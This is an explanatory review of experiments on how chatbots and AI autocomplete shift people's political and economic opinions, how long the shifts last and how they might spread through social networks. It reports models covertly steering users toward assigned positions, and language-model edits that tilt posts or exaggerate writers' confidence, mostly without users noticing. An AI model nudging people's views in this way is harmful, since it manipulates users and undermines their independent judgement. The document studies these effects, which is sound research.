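Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked whether people move toward the position of the model they talk to. To measure the models' positions, they first had 43 models answer policy questions from a large survey of American voters, and placed the answers on the same scale as the voters'. On government spending and welfare, a large majority of the models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. On taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

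The researchers chose the most liberal and most conservative models on each of four topics: taxes, immigration, gun control and policing. The 1,523 participants considered one proposal on each topic, and in most cases they talked to a model about it for three minutes before saying whether they supported it. The researchers told some of the models to argue for their side and told the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

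Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on people's views. The estimated shift was 0.2 percentage points away from the model's own position. Instructing the models to argue raised their effect by 10.6 points. A comparison model that presented both sides didn't shift people's views.

The researchers decided in advance on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and the result rules out an effect that large. By a rough conversion from their published figures, the true effect is between 2 points away from the model's position and 1.4 points toward it, well short of the 4 points or so that a shift of 0.1 SD would produce. But the conversations could have moved 1 person in 100, and a gradual shift could consist of steps that small.

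The models' leanings on survey questions may not have carried over into the conversations, which would explain the null result. Unsteered conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the survey 50 percent of the time, the rate expected if the models had no leaning.

Another part of the study supports this explanation. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models and had three other models judge the answers. The judges rated between 64 and 80 percent of each model's answers as neutral. For example, they rated 17.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as liberal and 2.8 percent as conservative. The judges often disagreed with each other, so these figures are approximate. Economic inequality was among the subjects where the newer models most often gave liberal answers to questions that the original ChatGPT had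 answered neutrally.

If most answers are neutral, the average effect has to be small. If each of Claude's leaning answers moved people as much as answers from a model instructed to persuade, and the conservative answers cancelled out some of the liberal ones, the average shift would be about 1.6 points to the left. The actual shift would probably be smaller, because leaning answers aren't written to persuade.

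Among the study's four topics, the effect was largest for taxes, where people's odds of taking the model's side rather than the other one were 1.68 times as high as they would have been without any influence. But this figure combines results from models that argued and models that behaved naturally, so it isn't evidence about ordinary use.

The abstract of *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* reports that people who discussed politics with a chatbot were up to 5 points more likely to express its preferences, "even in information-seeking contexts". This appears to be an earlier result from the same project, and it needs similar care because the newer experiment separated natural conversations from instructed ones and found an effect only in the instructed ones.

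Shu and colleagues' small effect and Aldahoul and colleagues' null result don't necessarily conflict, since both are compatible with a true effect of around 0.03 SD. It is also plausible that the true effects differ. Shu's participants all read a finished text with a consistent slant about events most of them knew little about, then answered several questions on a fine scale. Aldahoul's participants steered their own short conversations, mostly about subjects Americans already have strong opinions about, then chose between support and opposition.

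### Writing with a model's suggestions

People also use models to write emails, posts and essays, some of them about policy. A model can influence these users by making some views easier to express than others. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term latent persuasion for this influence. For example, a tenant who starts an email to her council member with "Rents are rising because" might see the suggestion "the city has not built enough homes" appear in grey. She can accept it by pressing a key, but she has to think of any other explanation herself.

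Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. Their sentences were about twice as likely to support the assistant's side as sentences by people who wrote alone.

The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 35 percent of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant had favoured it. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

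Laziness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. Even those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's side.

A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell, and including Jakesch, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some of them with suggestions from a model that favoured it. The people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. If answers had an SD of about 1.2 points, this would be around 0.4 SD, or twice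 the effect in the 2023 experiment.

Another group in that experiment read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and their views shifted less. So something about getting the suggestions while writing must have added to the effect, beyond the information they contained.

About 30 percent of the people with the biased assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions moved too. They weren't a random sample, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

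The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified crops and fracking. This time the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's views changed. People who saw biased suggestions shifted toward the position the suggestions supported, while the control group's views didn't change. Fracking was the closest of these topics to economic policy, and nobody in either study wrote about rents, wages or tariffs.

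In these experiments, users thought they were getting ordinary writing help, but the researchers had instructed the model to favor one side and made its slant extreme. In the 2023 study, 86 percent of the full sentences that the model suggested supported its assigned side. The researchers had to repeat the hidden instruction throughout the text because the model otherwise started to follow the writer's own opinion. An assistant without such instructions might therefore mostly help people write what they already think.

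### Three things a person can fail to notice

Suppose the tenant reads several of the chatbot's answers about rents over a month and becomes less supportive of rent caps. She may not notice that the answers are slanted, or that her own view has changed. She may also know that she has changed her mind but credit her own reflection, or a conversation with a neighbour, instead of the chatbot.

The experiments measured these separately only in part.

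| What a person could notice | Writing in 2023 (Jakesch and colleagues) | Writing in 2026 (Williams-Ceci's team, in Dolan and Science News) | Open discussion (*DeliberationBench*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text leans | 10% noticed when the model agreed with them, 30% when it didn't | About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced | No direct question |
| Her view changed | People recalled their earlier view as closer to the model's, by 0.14 SD | No separate figure | 44% said the chat had changed their views |
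| The text caused the change | 34% saw an effect on their argument when the model agreed with them, about 20% when it didn't | Most denied any influence | The same 44% |

The three-quarters figure comes from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. It probably overstates how many people did not notice the slant, because the question was whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Someone who found them one-sided but reasonable might still have agreed. Even so, it seems unlikely that most people noticed the assistant argued for only one side.

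People noticed the model's bias more easily when it went against their own views, probably because a suggestion that matches what someone was about to write just seems helpful. So if most of a society mildly favours rent caps, a chatbot that also favours them could strengthen that view with few people noticing or complaining.

The result about memory is the best evidence that people can lose track of their own opinions. After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions almost identical, but their recollections differed in the direction of the model they had used. The difference was 0.14 SD, more than half as large as the shift in their current opinions. Some participants had apparently adopted a new view and remembered it as their old one. With about 500 people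 in each group, though, a difference of that size is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

The 44 percent in *DeliberationBench* who said the chatbot had changed their views are evidence against the idea that influence goes unnoticed in open discussion. Someone who discusses a proposal for ten minutes sees the arguments, can object to them and knows roughly which one changed her mind.

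But it was easy to answer yes, because changing one's view of any one proposal in the topic was enough, and the question itself prompted participants to look for a change. Some of the 56 percent who did not answer yes presumably changed their views without realising it. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare each person's answer with how much their ratings changed beyond ordinary variation.

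People can also know that they have changed their minds without noticing that the chatbot favoured one side. Someone who says that the chatbot talked her out of supporting a wealth tax may not have noticed which arguments it left out. *DeliberationBench* participants rated how accurate and compelling the chatbot was, but those ratings don't show whether they thought it favoured a side.

Shu and colleagues report no measure of awareness, so we don't know whether readers of the GPT-4o summaries noticed anything. The summaries were accurate and the effect was small, so probably few did.

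### Why warnings work in some settings and not in others

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. According to Dolan, neither group's opinions moved any less than those of people who were told nothing. This counts against the idea that people are influenced because they don't notice a lean.

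*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) found the opposite. The researchers warned participants that models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent.

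In the larger of the two experiments, GPT-4.1 tried to change the minds of 1,992 people on whether their neighbourhood should have denser housing. Before and after, participants also gave their views on zoning reform and new construction, and chose whether $100 should go to a charity that works against gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform. People who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less on a 100-point scale that combined all these measures. In the other experiment, where Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, telling people which side the model would take worked no better than the general warning.

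As with the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, regression to the mean could hide part of the reduction, but the reduction could also look larger than it is if participants were less eager to please the researchers.

The effect of a warning seems to depend on its content. The general notice that made no difference in that earlier experiment described a bias with no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct, and readers could easily find that reassuring. Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people a reason to suspect an intention to persuade, as did DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning that the model favoured the other party.

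The difference between arguing with a reader and helping her write probably matters more. When a chatbot argues that denser housing lowers rents, a reader who has been warned can discount the argument as coming from a source with an agenda. Autocomplete suggests the next few words of her own sentence, and she accepts or rejects them based on whether they fit. By the time she finishes, the argument is in her own post, and she has no opponent to distrust.

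Psychologists have several explanations for how writing can change opinion. People may infer what they think from what they have written, adjust their views to avoid feeling inconsistent, or find that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. A warning about bias wouldn't obviously prevent any of these. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find out which explanation is right, and wondered whether warnings would work only if they appeared alongside the suggestions.

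Chance could also explain part of the contrast. If the researchers split the 1,097 people in the second autocomplete experiment evenly among four groups, they would probably have detected a reduction in the effect if the warning had halved it, but could have missed a reduction of a fifth.

The tenant's question about rents falls between these cases. She reads someone else's explanation, so in principle she could discount it, as Orchinik and Rand's participants did after being warned. But those participants were about to talk with a model that was trying to persuade them, and the conversation may have confirmed their suspicions. An ordinary answer that lists a shortage of homes first and rent caps last would not confirm hers. None of these experiments tested a warning on answers like that.

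## Do the effects last, and do they add up?

Most of the opinion change that researchers measure right after a political conversation with a chatbot disappears within a month. A small part has lasted for most of a year. Whether small changes can build up depends largely on how slowly that part fades.

There is little evidence on whether the effects last, because few researchers contact their participants again. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinion immediately after people had read the model's text or talked to it. The follow-ups described below tested chatbots that researchers had set up to argue, play a part or steer the conversation, so nobody seems to know how long the influence of an ordinary answer lasts.

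### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again a month after GPT-4o tried to persuade them. In one set of conversations, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42 percent. The issues included taxation and housing, but the figures combine all the issues.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the people who had talked with models or human experts about British policy, typically ten months after the conversation. The models had originally moved agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. About 14 percent of that effect remained, or 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered a plan for the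 follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than their main results.

Together, the two studies suggest that opinion change fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 60 percent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, a 12.9-point shift would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about a third of the change in Americans' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump remained more than a month after a conversation with an AI. The share would be about a quarter if the effect had vanished completely among the 16 percent of participants who didn't return.

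Lin and colleagues' method may overstate how much of the effect lasted. Comparing the groups again at the follow-up can easily miss a real effect, because by then the effect is smaller and some people have dropped out. Lin and colleagues instead checked whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. But someone who answers carelessly at first and corrects herself after the conversation will probably give the corrected answer a month later too, and this method would count her as evidence that persuasion lasts. When Lin and colleagues did compare the groups directly, the estimate was 26 percent of the original effect, and chance alone could have produced it.

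### The one follow-up on an economic policy

Free trade seems to be the only conventional economic policy for which anyone has published a separate follow-up. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), GPT-4o talked with Americans about either free trade agreements or legalizing kidney sales. The chatbot explained why the participant's own party supported the policy, or why the other party opposed it. A control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own view.

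People who had discussed free trade with the chatbot became more favourable to it, and nearly all of that increase remained a week later. But by then the control group had also become slightly more favourable. Across the two topics, the gap between chatbot users and the control group shrank by almost two-thirds in a week. The remaining gap could be due to chance, and the true share of the original gap that lasted could be anything from none to about four-fifths.

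An earlier experiment in the same thesis used GPT-3.5 and followed opinions on kidney markets for 18 weeks. The gap between the treatment and control groups fell to about 60 percent of its original size after one week and about a third after seven, and from week seven on it was too small to distinguish from zero. Sheen describes the change as lasting because participants' average view after 18 weeks was still more favourable than at the start. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it doesn't settle whether the change lasted.

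Sheen also asked participants in the free trade and kidney experiment what they remembered. People with a more vivid memory of the conversation had moved slightly further after a week, but people who could accurately recall one of the arguments had not. If this holds for other subjects, a tenant could keep a new opinion about rent caps after forgetting the reasons for it, and would then find it hard to check whether those reasons were good.

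### Other beliefs, values and feelings

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. ChatGPT then challenged the theory in three rounds of conversation, or discussed something unrelated with the control group. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the two experiments involved 2,190 Americans, and belief fell by about 20 percent on average among those whose theory ChatGPT challenged. The effect was still there two months later.

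In April 2026, Teng, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements grew over two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and others with a neutral chatbot. On the researchers' index of persuasion, the gap between the two chatbots was 0.107 right after the conversations and 0.128 about two weeks later.

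Such a small increase among the 47 people who returned is not good evidence that the effect grew. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between people's ratings right after the conversation and at the follow-up. The design is also a problem, because the chatbot tried to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise those below it, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion. The researchers say that additional checks ruled this out. The study does suggest that some moral judgements can stay changed for two weeks, but it would need repeating with many more people.

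A larger experiment, with 400 people, also found no fading after two weeks, though it measured a general attitude. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. An estimated 102 percent of the effect remained, with a margin of error from about half to one and a half times the original effect.

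Changes in feelings about political opponents seem to fade much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They ended up 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than a comparison group of Democrats who had chatted about cats and dogs. Most of this difference was gone within a week.

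In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (June 2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues reported a similar result over a longer period. They had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Some combinations reduced hostility between the parties, especially when the chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed with the participant. These effects were no longer detectable when 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later.

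We can learn little from this result about how long a change of opinion lasts, because the conversations hadn't detectably changed participants' own positions. One effect did last, which was that people who had talked with a supposed member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw a wider gap between their own view and their party's. The effect was 5.4 points at first and 3.9 at the follow-up, so changes in beliefs about what other people think may last longer than changes in feelings toward those people.

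| Study | What the researchers followed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | A small part |
| Sheen | Free trade and kidney markets, combined | 1 week | 36%, possibly none |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Readiness to accept being wrong | 2 weeks | About 100% |
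| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | About 100%, in a very small sample |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Hostility between parties | At least 4 weeks | None detectable |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between candidates | More than 1 month | 25–34%, possibly less |
| Sheen | Kidney markets | 7 weeks | About 33%, possibly none |
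| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Effect still present |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | British policy questions | 5–10 months | 14% |

For political opinions, the best available guess is that about 40% of the effect remains after a month. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories may last longer because these theories rest on factual claims. Someone who accepts that a piece of evidence was false has little reason to start believing it again, whereas a voter keeps hearing arguments for and against rent caps. Economic opinions have elements of both, since a tenant may hold a factual belief that caps reduce building as well as a view about how much protection tenants deserve. A chatbot's effect on the factual belief might last longer, but none of these studies compared the two.

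### How small changes add up

Suppose that a tenant gets an answer about rents every month, that all the answers lean the same way, and that each one moves her opinion by *e* points. Suppose also that a share *r* of whatever shift she has built up survives from one month to the next. Right after the first answer, her opinion has moved by *e*. After the second, it has moved by *e* plus what is left of the first change, *re*. After the third, the total is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. If this continues, the total approaches

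total shift = *e* / (1 − *r*)

The total stops growing once the amount she loses each month equals the amount the next answer adds.

If each month adds 0.5 points on a 100-point scale and retention is 0.4, the total shift nearly reaches its limit of about 0.8 points in three months. If retention is 0.9, the limit is 5 points, and the shift reaches 3.6 after a year and 4.6 after two. If opinions start out evenly split with a standard deviation of 25 points, moving everyone by 0.8 points would switch about 1 person in 100 to the other side, and moving them by 5 points would switch about 8.

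A change of 0.5 points would then be 0.02 SD, small enough to be consistent with the experiments on ordinary use. The figure is only an illustration, because those experiments couldn't establish that the average effect was above zero.

Opinion change doesn't fade at a constant rate, so neither retention figure describes the evidence well. Combining the two follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a better guess, although they involved different people and mostly different models. About 39 percent of a change remained after one month and 14 percent after ten. Retention was therefore about 0.4 in the first month and, if the fading was steady after that, about 0.9 in each later month.

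On this pattern, a monthly change of 0.5 points would add up to about 1.8 points after a year and eventually approach 2.3. Uncertainty in the ten-month result alone could put the final figure anywhere from about 1.3 to 4.8 points.

The final figure also assumes that opinion change keeps fading after ten months, and nobody seems to have followed people for longer than that. If the last 14 percent never faded, each answer would permanently shift opinion by 0.07 points, and ten years of monthly answers would add up to more than 8 points. Researchers would therefore learn more about gradual influence by following people for several years than by taking another precise measurement minutes after a conversation.

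These totals apply only to people who get such an answer every month. Slightly fewer than one adult in ten habitually get news from chatbots. If one in ten got such an answer every month and shifted by 2.3 points, and nobody else moved, the average would move by 0.23 points, enough for fewer than 1 person in 200 to switch sides. AI summaries above search results reach many more people, but we don't know how often those people read one about economic policy.

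### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every answer pushes in the same direction, but an update can remove or reverse a model's lean. Suppose a model has leaned one way for a year with a retention of 0.9, and the tenant's opinion has moved by 3.6 points. If an update then removes the lean, half of that shift disappears in between six and seven months. If the update reverses the lean, her opinion returns to where it started in about five months. With a retention of 0.4, little of the shift would be left two months after the lean was removed, and all of it would be gone within a month if the lean was reversed. High retention would thus allow a large shift to build up and also make it slow to undo.

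The formula also assumes that the tenth answer moves her as much as the first, which is unlikely if she keeps getting the same explanation. Suppose each answer has half the effect of the one before. Even if none of the effect faded, the total could never exceed 1 point. With a retention of 0.9, it would peak at just under 0.8 points in the third month and then decline, even though she was still getting the same leaning answers.

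The effect may shrink more slowly if it depends on how far she is from the model's position. If the first answer moves her 0.5 points when she is 20 points away, and each later answer closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, the total comes to about 4 points instead of 5, and her opinion can't move past the model's.

Repetition could also slow the fading. Sheen cites older research on persuasion in which repeated messages had longer-lasting effects. A new answer about the housing shortage might remind the tenant of the last one as well as add to it. Retention would then be higher for someone who asks every month than for the participants in these studies, most of whom discussed an issue only once before the follow-up.

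The third problem is opposing messages. If a tenants' union moves her opinion back by 0.3 points a month, the net monthly change is 0.2 points, and with a retention of 0.9 the total approaches 2 points instead of 5. If the union moves her by as much as the chatbot does, the total is zero. The measured retention may already reflect some of this effect, because participants kept hearing other arguments between the two surveys. But those arguments were not replies to the chatbot. A campaign that knew which explanation people were getting could answer it directly, and would probably cancel more of its effect.

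### Experiments with repeated conversations

No one seems to have compared the economic policy opinions of people who used chatbots normally for months with those of a control group. The existing repeated-session experiments are short and mostly concern other subjects.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the schedule needed to test whether effects add up. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same subject (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation). After each conversation, they reported how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data, which are public, but doesn't test whether the changes accumulated.

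The data couldn't fully settle that question. Everyone talked with a model, so there was no control group. People's own reports of how far they moved are also a poor measure of influence they may not notice. Of the 2,644 people who registered, those who completed all four conversations may have been unusually interested or patient. The website encouraged them to challenge the model, and the researchers told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments, so the conversations were more like debates than like looking something up.

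In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), most of the 527 American participants argued with a chatbot, either for or against their own view, in two sessions 14 days apart. Economic topics included unionisation in the first session and Trump's economic policies in the second. The researchers measured opinions on these topics, but the topic changed between sessions, so the second conversation couldn't add to the first one's effect on the same opinion.

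One result from Zhu and colleagues is weak evidence that a second session may do less than the first. Participants who argued for their own view reported becoming slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives during the first session, but reported no further gain in the second. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and repeated sessions may affect empathy and opinions about unions differently.

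The most recent experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, September 2026), had more sessions but lasted only five consecutive days. In it, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a model for relationship advice. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey the participant had completed, and a third had no personal information. The researchers asked participants how close they felt to the AI and how willing they were to share personal information and take advice, but didn't measure their political or economic views.

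Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. They could compare personalised models with an ordinary one, but not with five days of using no model. The result still matters for the formula, because how a person sees a chatbot can change as she uses it. If a tenant came to trust its explanations more over several months, later answers could shift her views more than earlier ones did, whereas they would shift her views less if she noticed mistakes and lost trust in it.

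## How could changes in individuals become a change in the shared view?

Fewer than one adult in ten regularly gets news from a chatbot, so chatbots can change a society's shared view of rent caps only if their effect also reaches other people. It could spread through conversations and posts, through people's beliefs about what everyone else thinks, through officials and journalists who draft with models, or through later models trained on text that earlier ones wrote. Researchers have measured parts of these routes, but nobody seems to have traced any of them from a model's answer to a change in what a society takes for granted.

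### Posts that a model has polished

Many people let a language model rewrite what they post. LinkedIn offered a button for this for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a slant in Grok's explanations of X posts to one line of its prompt. They also tested whether having a language model rewrite a post changes the opinion it expresses.

Nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families received human-written texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. For the minimum wage, the only clearly economic topic, the models turned single sentences arguing for or against it into short social media posts. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with sentences that people had labelled. On this topic, it agreed with the human labels 90 percent of the time.

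The nine models turned between 7.7 and 27.0 percent of the arguments against the minimum wage into posts that the software classified as supporting it. They turned only 0.2 to 2.7 percent of the arguments in favour into posts classified as opposing it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model in the test, the figures were 8.2 and 1.2 percent.

An employer who writes that a higher minimum wage reduces employment would presumably notice if a language model's edit reversed the claim, and wouldn't post the result. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore left such reversals out of their main analysis and looked for smaller changes in how strongly a post supported its side. Nearly every model shifted posts on most topics consistently in one direction. Reversals were more common in the same direction, so the smaller edits to posts about the minimum wage probably favour it too.

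Some reversals may have occurred because the model misunderstood the post. For example, one small model rewrote a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax as a call for climate action. No people checked the rewritten posts, so errors in the scoring software could also explain part of the pattern. But when the researchers told one model to hold conservative or liberal views, its edits generally shifted as expected, which suggests that the scores do reflect political direction.

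A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted its edits (correlation 0.41). An audit that asks a model for its opinion on the minimum wage could therefore miss how it changes other people's posts when editing them.

### From edited posts to a shifted average

Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated what such edits could do to a population by extending a standard model of how opinions spread, which the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, her new opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion and the opinions she sees her contacts express. The weight on her initial opinion is λ, so if λ = 0.3, her initial opinion counts for 30 percent and the opinions she sees count for 70 percent.

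What she sees has passed through a language model. The language model keeps a share *m* of each opinion and replaces the rest with its own neutral point, ν, so an opinion *x* appears to others as

*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra, invisible contact whose opinion never changes.

Suppose that λ is 0.3, *m* is 0.9, the average opinion starts at 0.5 and the neutral point is 0.7. In the first round, the average post appears at 0.52, so the direct shift is 0.02. People give these posts 70 percent of the weight, which moves the average opinion to 0.514. In the next round, the language model edits posts that start from 0.514, and the average opinion rises to 0.523. The steps get smaller, and the average settles at about 0.538, a total shift of 0.038, which is almost twice the direct shift.

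If everyone is equally attached to their first view and has the same total influence on others, the ratio of the final shift to the direct one is

amplification = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

In the example, this is 0.7 divided by 0.37, or about 1.9. The result depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured for economic policy.

| Weight on the first view (λ) | Amplification | Final shift from a direct shift of 0.02 |
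|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.008 |

When λ is above about 0.47, the final shift is smaller than the direct shift. The average also can't move past the neutral point, so with these numbers amplification can't exceed 10, however easily people are swayed.

The 0.02 is the shift in the views expressed in posts. People's own views first shift by only 0.014, and the final shift is 2.7 times that.

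In this model, the amplification comes from editing the same opinions again in every round. Conversation alone doesn't add any. If a chatbot changed some people's first views and everyone then wrote their own posts, the final average would move as far as the average first view had. The tenant would draw her flatmate toward the shortage explanation, but her flatmate would draw her part of the way back. For answers that people read in private, an amplification of 1 is therefore a reasonable starting guess, unless the readers have more influence than most.

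### The simulated maximum and its assumptions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real follower networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million connections. They assumed that 60 percent of users edited every post with Gemma 3 12B, and took the size of the edits from their experiment. For posts on abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the direct shift from the edits.

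That was the highest ratio across many combinations of settings, so it isn't a forecast. In the simple formula, a ratio of 8.9 would require λ to be about 0.1 or lower, so people would give at least about nine-tenths of the weight to what others seem to think. With λ at 0.3, the ratio can't go above 2.3. The simulations used more complicated edits and uneven networks, so their results may not match the formula exactly.

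The formula assumes that a language model edits every post. If it edited only one post in ten, the direct shift in the example would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and the final shift from 0.038 to about 0.005.

In the main simulations, the same people used the language model throughout. In an appendix, people with stronger opinions became less likely to use it, and the average opinion moved further toward the language model's side, although one might expect the effect to weaken. When people instead became less attached to their first views as their contacts disagreed with them more, the average moved less. Neither result is easy to guess in advance, and real people might not follow either rule.

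A more serious omission is that nobody in the model resists the shift. Seeing more support for a minimum wage always makes people favour it more. In reality, an employers' association could notice that posts were starting to sound alike and begin an opposing campaign, and some readers would distrust a view because it seemed to be everywhere. The simulations also leave out news, elections and rent increases.

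In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) write that hidden biases "spread through online networks and shape public opinion". They measured the biases in the edits but only simulated their spread.

### What people think everyone else believes

A person's view of a policy depends partly on what she thinks most other people believe. She may adopt a view because it seems sensible, or keep quiet about her own because she thinks she is in the minority.

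Suppose that 60 of the 100 residents at a meeting support a rent cap and 40 oppose it. A third of the supporters have heard that economists all reject caps, and they stay quiet to avoid embarrassing themselves. If everyone else speaks, the residents hear 40 voices on each side. Other supporters may then conclude that they are losing and go quiet as well. Public opinion researchers call this a spiral of silence. It could change what a town takes for granted before any resident changes their mind about rent caps.

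Language models could start a spiral of silence, in which people keep quiet because they think their opinion is unpopular, by making economists seem to agree more than they do. In Gürdal and Torul's tests, models chose "uncertain" about half as often as economists did. But Sapienza and Zingales found that telling people what economists believed hardly changed their opinions. Their study didn't measure whether it made people less willing to voice an unpopular opinion, so the spiral remains a hypothesis.

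Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured something close to perceived consensus. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on a rating, notes or the person's own draft. Participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred the model's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

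About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written any of them. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme with AI help, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. Confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers who had sounded among the least sure of themselves, but by only 2.6 points for those who had sounded among the most sure. So a resident who is unsure about rent caps may sound nearly as certain as a campaigner if she asks a model to write her comment to the council.

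If many people write this way, readers will see less doubt than there is. But making both supporters and opponents sound more extreme would make society look more divided. Readers would get a false impression of consensus only if models also pushed posts toward one side, as in the minimum wage experiment, or if one side used models more than the other. Röttger and colleagues didn't ask readers what they thought most people believed, so the effect on readers' impressions of public opinion is untested.

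In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed the impression a writer made, and close to zero where it had changed that impression little. Readers also entrusted slightly more real money to writers who had used AI.

This distortion would be hard to remove. Warning writers about it didn't make them edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. Röttger and colleagues roughly halved the exaggeration of people's positions by generating several drafts and choosing the one that software predicted would distort least. But writers then preferred the AI version 49 percent of the time instead of 59, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to use this method.

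The follow-up by Kim and colleagues suggested that changed beliefs about one's own party can last for weeks, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on beliefs about what economists or the public think.

### Drafts that reach many readers

A model can shift average opinion by more than its direct effect on users if those users have unusual influence over others. A reporter who asks a chatbot why rents are rising might pass its explanation on to 50,000 readers. An official might include the explanation in a briefing that a minister reads before deciding whether to cap rents.

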